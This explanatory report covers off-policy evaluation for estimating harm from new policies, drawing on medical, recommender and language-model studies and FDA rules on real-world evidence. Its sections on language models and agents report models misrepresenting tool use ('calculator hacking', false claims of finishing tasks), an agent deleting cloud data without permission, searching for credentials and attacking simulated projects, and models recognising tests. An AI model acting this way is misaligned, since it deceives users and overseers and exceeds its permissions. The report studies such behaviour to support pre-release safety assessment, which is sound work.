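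Other conditions depend on how harm happens and who records it. The near-miss count leaves out any patients who are harmed without a warning sign. If nurses watch patients on B more closely, they will record more of its near misses. A policy that makes several decisions may also control what happens after a near miss, for example by giving more sedation when it should give less, in which case the old conversion rate would no longer apply.

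The ideal near-miss score would be the probability of eventual harm, given what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues discuss this score for language models and point out that calculating it at the start already requires solving the original problem. Learning it from examples is also hard when the event almost never occurs. They therefore use a rough score only to steer the sampling, and still count the real event. A poor score wastes samples and can make the estimate very noisy, but it doesn't change what they are measuring. An assessor who counts near misses in logs is measuring the near misses instead of the harm, so if they are poorly chosen, the estimate can be precise but misleading about the risk of harm.

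## How accurate have these estimates been when checked?

To check an off-policy estimate, someone has to run the target policy and measure what happens. Most checks use a simulator, where doing so takes few resources and harms no one. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that researchers usually test estimators on synthetic or partly synthetic problems because ordinary logs don't contain the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

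### Thirty-three methods in eight environments

Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran thousands of such tests in eight environments for *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The environments include small graphs and grids, a weak car that has to climb a hill, and the Atari driving game Enduro, with episodes of 2 to 1,000 steps. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to get its true value. They gave every behaviour policy full coverage, so their results don't include the errors that missing actions cause.

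Voloshin and colleagues compared four kinds of importance sampling, eight "direct" methods (which mostly learn a value function or a model of the environment), and 21 hybrids such as doubly robust estimation. No method won consistently. The table shows how often some methods came within 10% of the best method's performance. The last figure in the table comes from the 2019 version of the study.

| Method | Share of test conditions near the top |
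|---|---|
| MAGIC, using fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| Weights on long-run state visits | 19.0% |
| Self-normalised doubly robust, using fitted Q evaluation | 17.8% |
| Self-normalised per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

The best method depended on the conditions. Over long horizons, weighting state visits did much better than importance sampling in simple environments, but was hard to set up when the state was an image. Fitted Q evaluation did best with little data. Hybrid methods far outperformed direct methods when the researchers hid part of the state, but often did worse than direct methods when the environment was random or the analyst had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities.

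A difference between the policies can reduce accuracy more than a long horizon does, although theory attributes much of the error to long horizons. In one comparison, a longer horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, which has the longest episodes, no direct method convincingly beat simply assuming that the new policy does as well as the old one. SR-DICE had the same problem with Atari games.

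### Harder data

The most widely used successor is the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021). It covers simulated robots and mazes, with 10 to 96 target policies per task. In the easier half, the logs are varied and the target policies were learned from them. In the harder half, the logs come from sources such as random exploration and human demonstrations, and the target policies were learned from other data.

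No method came close to perfect on any measure. The rank correlation between estimated and true values (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.69 in the easier half and 0.25 in the harder half. On some tasks a learned model gave every policy a similar value, while one version of fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated the bad policies. The second error is more dangerous for an assessor, who mainly needs to catch bad policies.

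Other tests also found that accuracy depends on how far a policy strays from the data. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), rank correlations exceeded 0.9 on most tasks for training methods that keep a policy close to the logged behaviour. On difficult movement tasks, they were much lower for a method without that restriction. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) reports that each standard estimator it tested had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, meaning that it tended to rank worse policies higher on that task.

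Researchers still use these tasks and measures, for example in *STITCH-OPE* (2025) and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025). *RoboFQE* (2026) extends the tests to robots that act on camera images. It compares a form of fitted Q evaluation with three world models, which predict step by step what a robot will see. On the longest tasks, all three world models had relative errors above 50%, while RoboFQE's stayed below 6%. One world model tended slightly to rank better policies below worse ones, with a correlation of −0.24.

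The same study also compared the rankings with the policies' success rates. By that measure, one of the world models ranked policies most accurately on the three sets of shorter tasks, so the best evaluator depended on whether policies were judged by value or by success rate.

### A correct ranking can hide a wrong value

A developer choosing among several policies only needs to know which is best. Benchmarks measure this with rank correlation or with *regret*, the value lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate. A regulator with a safety limit needs the value itself. Suppose three policies have these harm rates:

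| Policy | True harm rate | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| C | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The estimates rank the three policies correctly, with zero regret, but each estimate is a fifth of the true rate. All three policies would therefore pass a 1% limit, although the true rates of two exceed it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also distinguishes ranking policies from measuring their absolute quality, and notes that deployment may require an absolute measure to judge the danger.

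The method with the lowest error doesn't always rank policies best. In the harder half of the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error and the lowest regret, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better.

Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found that offline evaluation can pick the better of two algorithms more reliably than an A/B test, which gives each algorithm to a separate group of users. Offline estimates for both algorithms use the same records, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the comparison. For example, if each offline estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 1.3 points.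 An A/B test with an independent standard error of 1 point per group would have a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. In this example, the offline method is slightly better at picking the better algorithm, but its standard error for each algorithm's value is four times as large. That larger error remains when an assessor compares one policy with a fixed limit, because there is no second estimate to cancel it.

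An error can look small when it is expressed as a share of the total value. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, reports an importance-sampling error in data on twins that was only 1.6% of the total value but 62% of the achievable difference between policies.

### Checks against real outcomes

Online businesses can check estimates by running the policies on real users. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) compares offline estimates with the results of online tests of product recommendations. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues studied offline evaluation for the same purpose at Spotify in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*. Weaver, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) came closer to a safety assessment in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences*.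 They looked for policies that would increase listeners' engagement without lowering a second measure, related to new releases, and compared their estimates with online results.

An experiment with discount coupons shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the outcome being estimated. Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, used data from an online shop that randomly assigned each of 39,687 users to one of three coupon policies. They estimated each policy's value from the other two policies' records and compared the estimate with the outcome among that policy's own users. They did this for two outcomes, whether a user consumed any content and the revenue the user brought in over seven days. The table gives each estimator's mean squared error as a multiple of the lowest in its column.

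| Estimator | Content consumption | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Outcome model alone | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Importance sampling with capped weights | 29.5 | 19.0 |

The outcome model was nearly as accurate as the best method for revenue, but its error for consumption was almost nine times the lowest, even though the users and policies were the same. An analyst who checked it only on revenue would have missed its poor accuracy on consumption.

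Medical estimates are harder to check, but a change in official rules sometimes makes it possible. In 2002, the United States began allocating donor livers by a score called MELD. Sun and colleagues used earlier records to estimate how long recipients would survive under the new rule, then compared the estimates with transplants from 2003 to 2005. Adding more recent records, from an intermediate policy in force from 2000 to 2002, raised the squared error by about 3%. The error fell by about 11% when the data included transplants made under MELD, but a regulator wouldn't have those records before approval.

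This check is limited because medical care and the mix of patients may have changed by 2003, and any effect of those changes would count as error in the estimate. The reward also counts only the survival of people who received a liver, so it leaves out anyone who died waiting for one.

The "true" value in a real-world check is often an estimate too. Li used three randomised trials to judge six estimators. In all three, a weighting or doubly robust method looked best when the reference value came from the same people as the estimates, but an outcome model alone looked best when it came from different people. Every method's error was also 48% to 114% higher with different people. The reference value relied on weighting, so when it came from the same people, it shared some random errors with the weighted estimates.

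### The dispute over the "AI Clinician"

The best-known medical claim of this kind had not been checked this way when researchers debated it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They used off-policy evaluation to estimate the policy's average value, which came out higher than that of the doctors' treatment. In a separate set of hospital records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

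In a 2019 critique, Jeter, Josef and colleagues asked whether the system had learned optimal treatment, and examined what it would recommend for individual patients. Later that year, Komorowski and colleagues responded to reviewers of their work with a paper explaining their methods in more detail.

The exchange was about how to interpret records, since doctors had not treated patients according to the policy. The result on matching doses doesn't settle the dispute either, because patients whose doses differed from the recommendations may have been harder to treat for unrecorded reasons. The study used a reward based on survival for both training and evaluation, so the dispute concerned an estimate under the policy's own reward.

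### How the estimator and its settings change the answer

The best estimator can change as the data set grows. Saito and colleagues also used the public logs described in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021), which record clicks on recommended items at a fashion retailer. With 30,000 records, all seven estimators had nearly the same average error, but an outcome model used by itself had the smallest errors in the worst 30% of trials. With 300,000 records, the outcome model's mean squared error was almost 11 times that of importance sampling with capped weights.

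They argue that a single test with one set of settings is weak evidence of reliability. Their procedure is to repeat the estimate with different settings, target policies and random samples of the data, then examine the whole range of errors. An assessor who doesn't know the true value can still do part of this by asking the developer for the estimates from every reasonable setting.

Estimated action probabilities were the largest source of error in Li's benchmark, which covers single decisions about whom to treat on a limited budget. With exact probabilities, importance sampling was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of test conditions. With estimated probabilities, that share rose to between 37% and 63%. The typical error of doubly robust estimation hardly changed. Li generated artificial logs whose action probabilities were hard to estimate, so the errors might be smaller in a simpler real system.

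Li also found that estimates came out too high when analysts used the same records to train and evaluate a policy, because the policy had partly adapted to chance features of those records. Training only the outcome model on separate records made the bias worse. Training the policy on separate records as well reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the estimate then describes the training procedure rather than one finished policy.

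Choosing between fitted value functions by testing their predictions on held-out records can favour the wrong one. Suppose every patient is equally likely to move from the start to "recovering" or "failing". Failing patients always suffer harm at the next step, and recovering patients never do.

| State | True chance of harm | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Recovering | 0% | 25% |
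| Failing | 100% | 75% |

The obvious test compares each prediction with any harm at that step plus the prediction for the next state. The true function has an average squared error of 0.125, because nobody can know at the start how a patient will fare. The wrong candidate has an error of 0.0625, because its predictions for the two later states are closer together. Choosing the function with the lower error therefore selects one that understates the danger to failing patients.

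van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this problem by comparing the candidates in pairs. They multiply each one-step error by the difference between two candidates' predictions before averaging. For the true function, the errors cancel and the average is zero. For the wrong candidate, it is about 0.03. Their method chooses the candidate with the smallest worst-case result, after a deduction that allows for all the candidates being imperfect. On the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation tasks it was about as accurate as an earlier tournament method.

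A tournament finds a candidate that is good compared with the others available, but all of them may be poor. An analyst who changes the reward must also run a new tournament. The same paper offers a version of the tournament that chooses between sets of state-action weights, and one choice can serve every reward function.

### Can the data show when to trust an estimate?

DataCOPE, a method from Sun and colleagues, forecasts where an estimate is likely to be wrong before anyone runs the policy. It uses several models that each predict a range of possible rewards, and it splits the uncertainty into two parts. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the models' disagreement about the average reward, which Sun and colleagues use to find unreliable predictions. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that the models expect even with plenty of data.

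Suppose the outcome is harm or no harm. If every model predicts a 50% chance of harm, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. More records of similar patients would help in the second case, but only new information about each patient could improve the predictions in the first.

On two medical data sets converted into single-decision problems, DataCOPE's uncertainties had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.94 with the actual errors, depending on the estimator. For the liver-transplant rule, the correlation was about 0.71. DataCOPE also flagged a group of patients on whom the models disagreed most. With records up to 2000, the squared error for this group was 34% above the average. A regulator could have used that warning to ask for closer monitoring of the group.

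Li tested effective sample size, a simpler warning sign. Across different ways of collecting the data, it separated reliable from unreliable importance-sampling estimates fairly well. Within a single set of logs, which is usually all an assessor has, it was much worse at identifying which policies had unreliable estimates, and its correlation with the error had the expected sign in only 58% of cases.

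When the treatment probabilities are poorly estimated, estimates with a higher effective sample size can even be less accurate. Using a crude model that gave everyone the same chance of treatment, Li found a typical error of 3.7% in the quarter of cases with the lowest estimated effective sample size and 34.9% in the quarter with the highest. The crude model makes the weights look equal, so it hides the very large weights that some records should have.

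### How many checks changed the reward?

Most of these tests did not check estimates under a changed reward. Voloshin and colleagues scored every policy on the environment's own reward, and so did the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark on most of its tasks. The table lists the checks closest to an assessor's situation, including three from earlier sections.

| Check | Reward used to judge the policy | How it differed |
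|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Reaching one fixed goal | The logs came from journeys to other goals |
| SR-DICE on simulated robots | 1,000 randomly generated rewards | Unrelated to the robots' task |
| Brain stimulation | Partly patients' satisfaction | Training used a brain signal and the strength of stimulation |
| Tutoring | Improvement between exams | Training used answers to individual problems |
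| Coupons | Content consumption and revenue | Two outcomes for the same policies |
| Music | Engagement and a measure for new releases | A second outcome that had to stay level |
| Liver transplants | Survival after a transplant | Allocation was meant to favour patients in most need |

The mazes are the only tasks on this list from the main benchmarks. In the versions with a four-legged robot, Fu and colleagues found that no method estimated the policies' values well, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero. The change of goal may not be the cause of these poor results, since the tasks are also long and complex and give a reward only at the goal. The target policies had also learned to reach the goal that the benchmark scored, whereas an assessor usually applies a reward that the policy never trained on.

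None of the seven checks measured a rare injury, so they provide no direct evidence of how accurate a log-based estimate of a new policy's rate of serious harm is likely to be.

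## Do the methods work for language models and agents?

The clinicians in the ventilator studies chose among two or eight actions. A language model's action is a whole reply, and it may never write the same reply twice. The model builds a reply from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token in turn. The probability of the reply is the product of these probabilities. The state is the conversation so far.

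Language models also make evaluation easier in one way, because an analyst can give an old prompt to a new model and read the reply. The equivalent in medicine would be going back and giving a past patient a different drug, which is impossible. If only a single reply matters, rerunning the prompt removes the mismatch between the two policies, and the analyst only needs a score for the new reply. Over several turns the mismatch returns, because the user in the logs was answering the old model.

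### Why importance weights fail on long texts

Reusing the old replies requires importance weights, which can become extreme even when the two models are very similar. If the new model typically gives each token it writes a probability about 2% higher than the old model does, their log-probabilities differ by about 0.02 *nats* per token, which adds up to about 10 nats over 500 tokens.

In large samples, the effective sample size is the number of logged replies divided by the average squared weight. A short calculation puts a lower limit on that average:

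average of w² under the old model = average of w under the new model ≥ e^(average of ln w under the new model) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

By Jensen's inequality, which holds for any set of weights, one effective record requires at least 22,000 logged replies, so a million logged replies give at most about 45 effective records. For replies of 1,000 tokens, one effective record requires at least 485 million logged replies.

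Real differences can be larger. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the logarithm of the weight for whole tasks on four tests of *agents*, which are language models that act through tools or commands. The logarithm's magnitude reached 18 to 35 nats, depending on the test.

### Evaluating a smaller choice

Weights are more useful if the analyst evaluates a choice with only a few options. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* limits each prompt to a list of candidate replies, such as the most frequent ones. The old model picks and ranks some of them, and a person then re-ranks them. The new model's value is the probability that its first choice matches the person's.

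Ordinary importance sampling weights compare the probabilities of whole ordered lists, and seven candidates have 5,040 possible orders. If the person's preference depends only on which replies the old model showed, not on their order, the analyst can weight by the set of replies instead. When the person ranks all seven, both models show the same set, so every weight is 1. The estimate is then the average probability that the new model would put the person's favourite first. In synthetic tests, a doubly robust version of this method was the most accurate, and ordinary importance sampling was the worst when people ranked every candidate.

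A ranking shows which reply a person prefers, but not whether any reply is acceptable. If every reply gives dangerous advice, one of them still ranks first. An assessor would need people to score the replies for harm.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated a different choice with few options. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model. At each turn, the coach used web search, code, email or no tool, and wrote either a concise or a detailed reply, which made eight possible actions. The students rated 280 of the 350 logged turns.

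Ozolcer and Bae scored the same policies in several ways. The tool reward was +1 for using a tool successfully, −1 for a failed use and 0 for not using one. A small engagement reward covered features such as speed and clarity, and the students' star ratings were a separate measure. The weighted total counted tool results more heavily for users with high health literacy, and ratings more heavily for the others.

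| Policy | Tools and engagement | User ratings | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 |

Always using a tool scored best on the total, even though never using one scored best on both separate measures. The columns use different scales and estimators, so the two measures don't sum to the total. The evidence is also very weak, because the 95% interval for the best total runs from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlaps all the others.

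Always using tools seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, lowering their estimated ratings by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using tools. But the study divided seven people into four groups, so this result may come from one or two users. The estimates also treat each turn separately, so they omit any effect of a tool on later turns. The text-writing model never changed, so the method evaluates decisions about when to use tools rather than a new language model.

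### Correcting a judge's scores for new replies

To evaluate a new language model, an analyst can have it answer old prompts. People have usually rated only the old model's replies, so many analysts ask another language model, a *judge*, to score the new ones. The judge's errors then carry over into the estimate, as with any predicted reward. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use the old human ratings to correct them:

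1. The judge scores the old replies, which people have rated, and the new ones, which they have not.
2. An *embedding* model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
3. The method weights the old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. It does this with *optimal transport*, which minimizes the total distance that weight has to move. In its simplest form, each new reply gives its share of the weight to the nearest old reply.
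4. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new replies, plus the weighted average of the human rating minus the judge's score on the old ones.

Suppose the judge rates 90% of the new replies as safe. Among the old replies, it was accurate on cautious ones but overestimated the safety rate of confident ones by 30 percentage points. If 10% of the old replies and 50% of the new ones are confident, an unweighted correction subtracts 3 points and gives 87%, while OTROPE would subtract 15 points and give 75%.

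In the main tests, a model's value was the share of comparisons in which people preferred its reply to another model's. The table gives the average error when several small judge models voted on each comparison. The last column shows the error with one much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, and no correction.

| Model evaluated | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | Large judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
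| GPT-4 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.013 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.159 |

OTROPE was the most accurate on average, although its error for Claude varied widely between repeats. With a simpler embedding, doubly robust estimation had a slightly lower error than OTROPE for GPT-4 (0.105 against 0.114). All three models are years old, and preference does not measure harm.

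Like ordinary importance weights, OTROPE's weights don't depend on the reward. An assessor could therefore reuse them if people rate the old replies for harm and the judge scores both sets of replies again. The method also doesn't need token probabilities, which companies often withhold.

But it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts that are close together in the embedding, which is doubtful for some harms. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" may be close together, yet a judge might be right about one and wrong about the other. Liu and colleagues decided against a ready-made embedding for their agent simulator because two texts that differ only by a "not" can be close together but have very different consequences.

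The old replies must also include something similar to every kind of reply the new model gives. Even then, the error bound can shrink slowly with more human ratings. If the old replies effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving the part of the bound that depends on human ratings takes about 1,000 times as many ratings.

### Replaying past conversations before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a model's misconduct from its replies to old prompts. The researchers take a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as hateful content or lying about tools. The forecast is the share of replies it flags. After release, the researchers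 run the same grader on the model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

Checking the same replies for another kind of misconduct only requires another grader. This makes it easy to evaluate one policy under many reward functions, but every result depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader that misses a harm before release will probably miss it afterwards too, so an accurate forecast of how often it flags replies doesn't prove that the forecast of harm is accurate.

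The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misconduct | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

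In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that replay forecasts across several releases were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. They also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts and cover only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the usual tests did so in 7.

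A much simpler forecast, that the previous model's rates would continue, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8. These categories matter most to an assessor, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

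The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In the nine categories that the difficult prompts also covered, six forecasts of misconduct for GPT-5.4 were too low, two were too high and one was right.

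To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. They calculate that the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 without them.

The researchers filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the real rates, they also corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The published results are therefore not a pure test of forecasts made in advance.

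A model may recognize an artificial test and behave better than usual, which is less of a problem with replay. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all traditional tests as tests. However, replay can't measure rare misconduct well, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates of misconduct. For six kinds of misconduct linked to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.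 An auditor could use WildChat to tell common misconduct from rare, but not to check whether a model meets a precise limit.

### Later turns and tools

Replay shows how the new model acts, but only in states the old model encountered. Suppose the new model gives a harmful reply to 2% of messages from distressed users and never to anyone else. If 5% of logged messages came from distressed users, replay forecasts a harmful reply rate of 0.1%. But if the new model's manner upsets people, so that 15% of messages after release come from distressed users, the real rate will be 0.3%.

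For GPT-5.4 this kind of error was fairly small, perhaps because the model was similar to its predecessor. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Both results concern the rate of misconduct per reply, so they don't show how well replay would detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Testing agents is also risky, because an unreleased model with real tools could delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original log, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them,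 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a pre-release replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor's. That is 53% fewer, but the counts are small. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Astra was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for passwords and other credentials.

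In 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original logs. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57%, so open suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI cautions that the results are more informative about use inside the company than about public use.

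Ordinary tasks can also miss dangerous situations. The same document describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as attacks on simulated open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. A random sample of everyday coding work would contain few situations like that.

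### Simulating an agent's whole task

A simulator can let the new agent's choices affect everything that follows. Liu and colleagues train one entirely on logs from other agents:

1. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
2. A *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, learns to generate the next observation from the history and the latest action.
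3. A small adapter converts the generated numbers into a form that the new agent can read.
4. The agent chooses an action, the simulator generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the task ends.
5. A separate part of the network, the reward head, predicts the reward at each step. The average total over many runs is the estimate.

During step 4, the method also steers each observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely. A real website can't respond to actions the agent hasn't taken yet. With exact importance ratios, this steering would have no effect, because the future ratios average to one. Liu and colleagues leave out the old agent's probabilities, which they treat as unknown, so the effect doesn't cancel. The simulator may therefore avoid unfamiliar situations, where an agent could be more likely to cause harm. But the steering helped to rank policies,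 since the rank correlation on a shopping test fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it.

The full method's rank correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across six comparisons and averaged 0.82, while the next-best estimator averaged 0.48. Five of the six comparisons each used only five policies, all versions of one agent that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. These five comparisons mostly test whether the simulator predicts worse results for more random behaviour. For one household-task agent, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues also note that they tested only the ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated values.

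An assessor could probably replace the reward head with one trained to predict harm, and keep the rest of the simulator. The logs would need enough labelled examples of the harm, and the compressed observations would need to keep the relevant details, such as whether a file contains private data. People can't easily check whether those details are kept, because the simulator produces lists of numbers instead of readable pages.

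Harm that lies in the action itself is easier to assess because the agent still writes its actions as text, so a judge model could read a simulated email or command directly, without a reward head. But the agent would be responding to simulated observations, and an error early in a task can affect every later step. Liu and colleagues tested rewards for completing tasks and answering questions, but not a measure of harm.

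## Do regulators ask for or accept such estimates?

Regulators do not ask for off-policy estimates by name. American medical-device law comes closest to accepting them, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some products based on evidence from ordinary patient records. European rules on high-risk AI, recommender systems and automated vehicles require developers to assess harm but largely let them choose how.

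### What the FDA accepts from patients' records

A manufacturer may send the FDA any kind of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The legal definition covers evidence ranging from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from it that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. An off-policy estimate may not easily fit this definition, because it uses data from patients whom the device did not treat.

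The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) explains when records can meet the standard. It replaced a 2017 version in December 2025. It defines *real-world data* as routinely collected data on patients' health or care, and *real-world evidence* as clinical evidence about a product that comes from analysing such data. The FDA does not endorse any one study design. Its examples include comparing a device's results with a fixed goal, comparing groups of patients in ordinary care, and adding records to a randomised trial. Off-policy evaluation is not among the examples, but the FDA does not rule out other designs.

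The agency's past decisions show what it has accepted. FDA's *Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (2026) describes 73 authorisations from fiscal years 2020 to 2025. The first is for TheraSphere, a radiation treatment for liver cancer. The manufacturer reviewed the records of 162 patients treated at three American sites and compared the results with two goals. More than 40% of patients had to respond to treatment, and at least 60% of responders had to keep the benefit for six months or longer. The manufacturer also submitted reports of adverse events from a period in which more than 20,000 Americans received the treatment.

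The manufacturer applied new measures of success to old records. All of these patients had received the product under review, so the manufacturer did not have to estimate the effects of a treatment that nobody had received. This is like scoring the ventilator clinicians' own policy under a harm reward.

Other authorisations used records as an *external control*, a comparison group of patients who had not used the new device. The results for the device itself still came from people who had used it. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records of existing care to estimate the results of the new policy.

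The list also includes several devices that use machine learning, such as software that predicts unstable blood circulation or the risk of an irregular heartbeat. A manufacturer can test such software by running it on old records and comparing its predictions with what happened. These predictions could not have affected the patients, so the recorded outcomes are the right comparison. For software that chooses drug doses, they may not be, because a different dose might have changed the outcome.

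None of the 73 titles refers to an off-policy estimate. The FDA selected the examples from public documents and does not claim that the list is complete, so other submissions may have included such an estimate.

### How the accepted methods compare

The FDA reports that some manufacturers used *propensity scores* to make groups of patients comparable. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient would receive a treatment, given the patient's record. For a single decision, this is the behaviour policy's action probability. Weighting each patient by the inverse of that probability is a form of importance sampling, so the agency is already familiar with part of the method.

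The accepted studies still need less from the data than an off-policy estimate for a policy that makes many decisions.

| | Study of a device that patients have used | Off-policy estimate for an untried policy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new treatment's results | Patients who received it | Patients who received other care |
| Decisions to adjust for | Usually one, whether the patient got the device | Every decision the policy would make |
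| Unrecorded influences that cause bias | Those that affected who got the device | Those that affected any decision along the way |
| Coverage | Comparable patients with and without the device | Clinicians sometimes did what the policy would do, in every state it would reach |
| Clinicians' reactions to the device | Already reflected in the results | Unknown |

A study that compares a device with a fixed performance goal does not need a second group of patients, but the goal must be sensible.

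The share of patients who receive the treatment a new policy recommends at every decision falls sharply as the number of decisions grows. If clinicians have an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of 24 hourly decisions, independently of earlier ones, that share is only about 0.5%.

The FDA asks manufacturers for a causal diagram of everything that affects the use of the device or the outcome, including factors missing from the data. For the ventilator policy, the diagram would have to include the clinician's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks. A reviewer could then see that the analysis leaves out an important influence, but the diagram would not supply the missing information.

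### Whose measure of harm, and whose data?

The manufacturer proposes the outcomes to measure, and the FDA decides whether the results justify approval. The agency encourages measures that patients or practising clinicians consider meaningful. The reward used in training has no special status, so a study can judge a learned policy by another measure.

If the records do not contain the preferred outcome, the FDA allows a manufacturer to use a proxy. The manufacturer has to consider whether the proxy is clinically relevant, and may need to collect more data or check the proxy against a more reliable source. For example, it could compare diagnoses in billing records with those in medical records.

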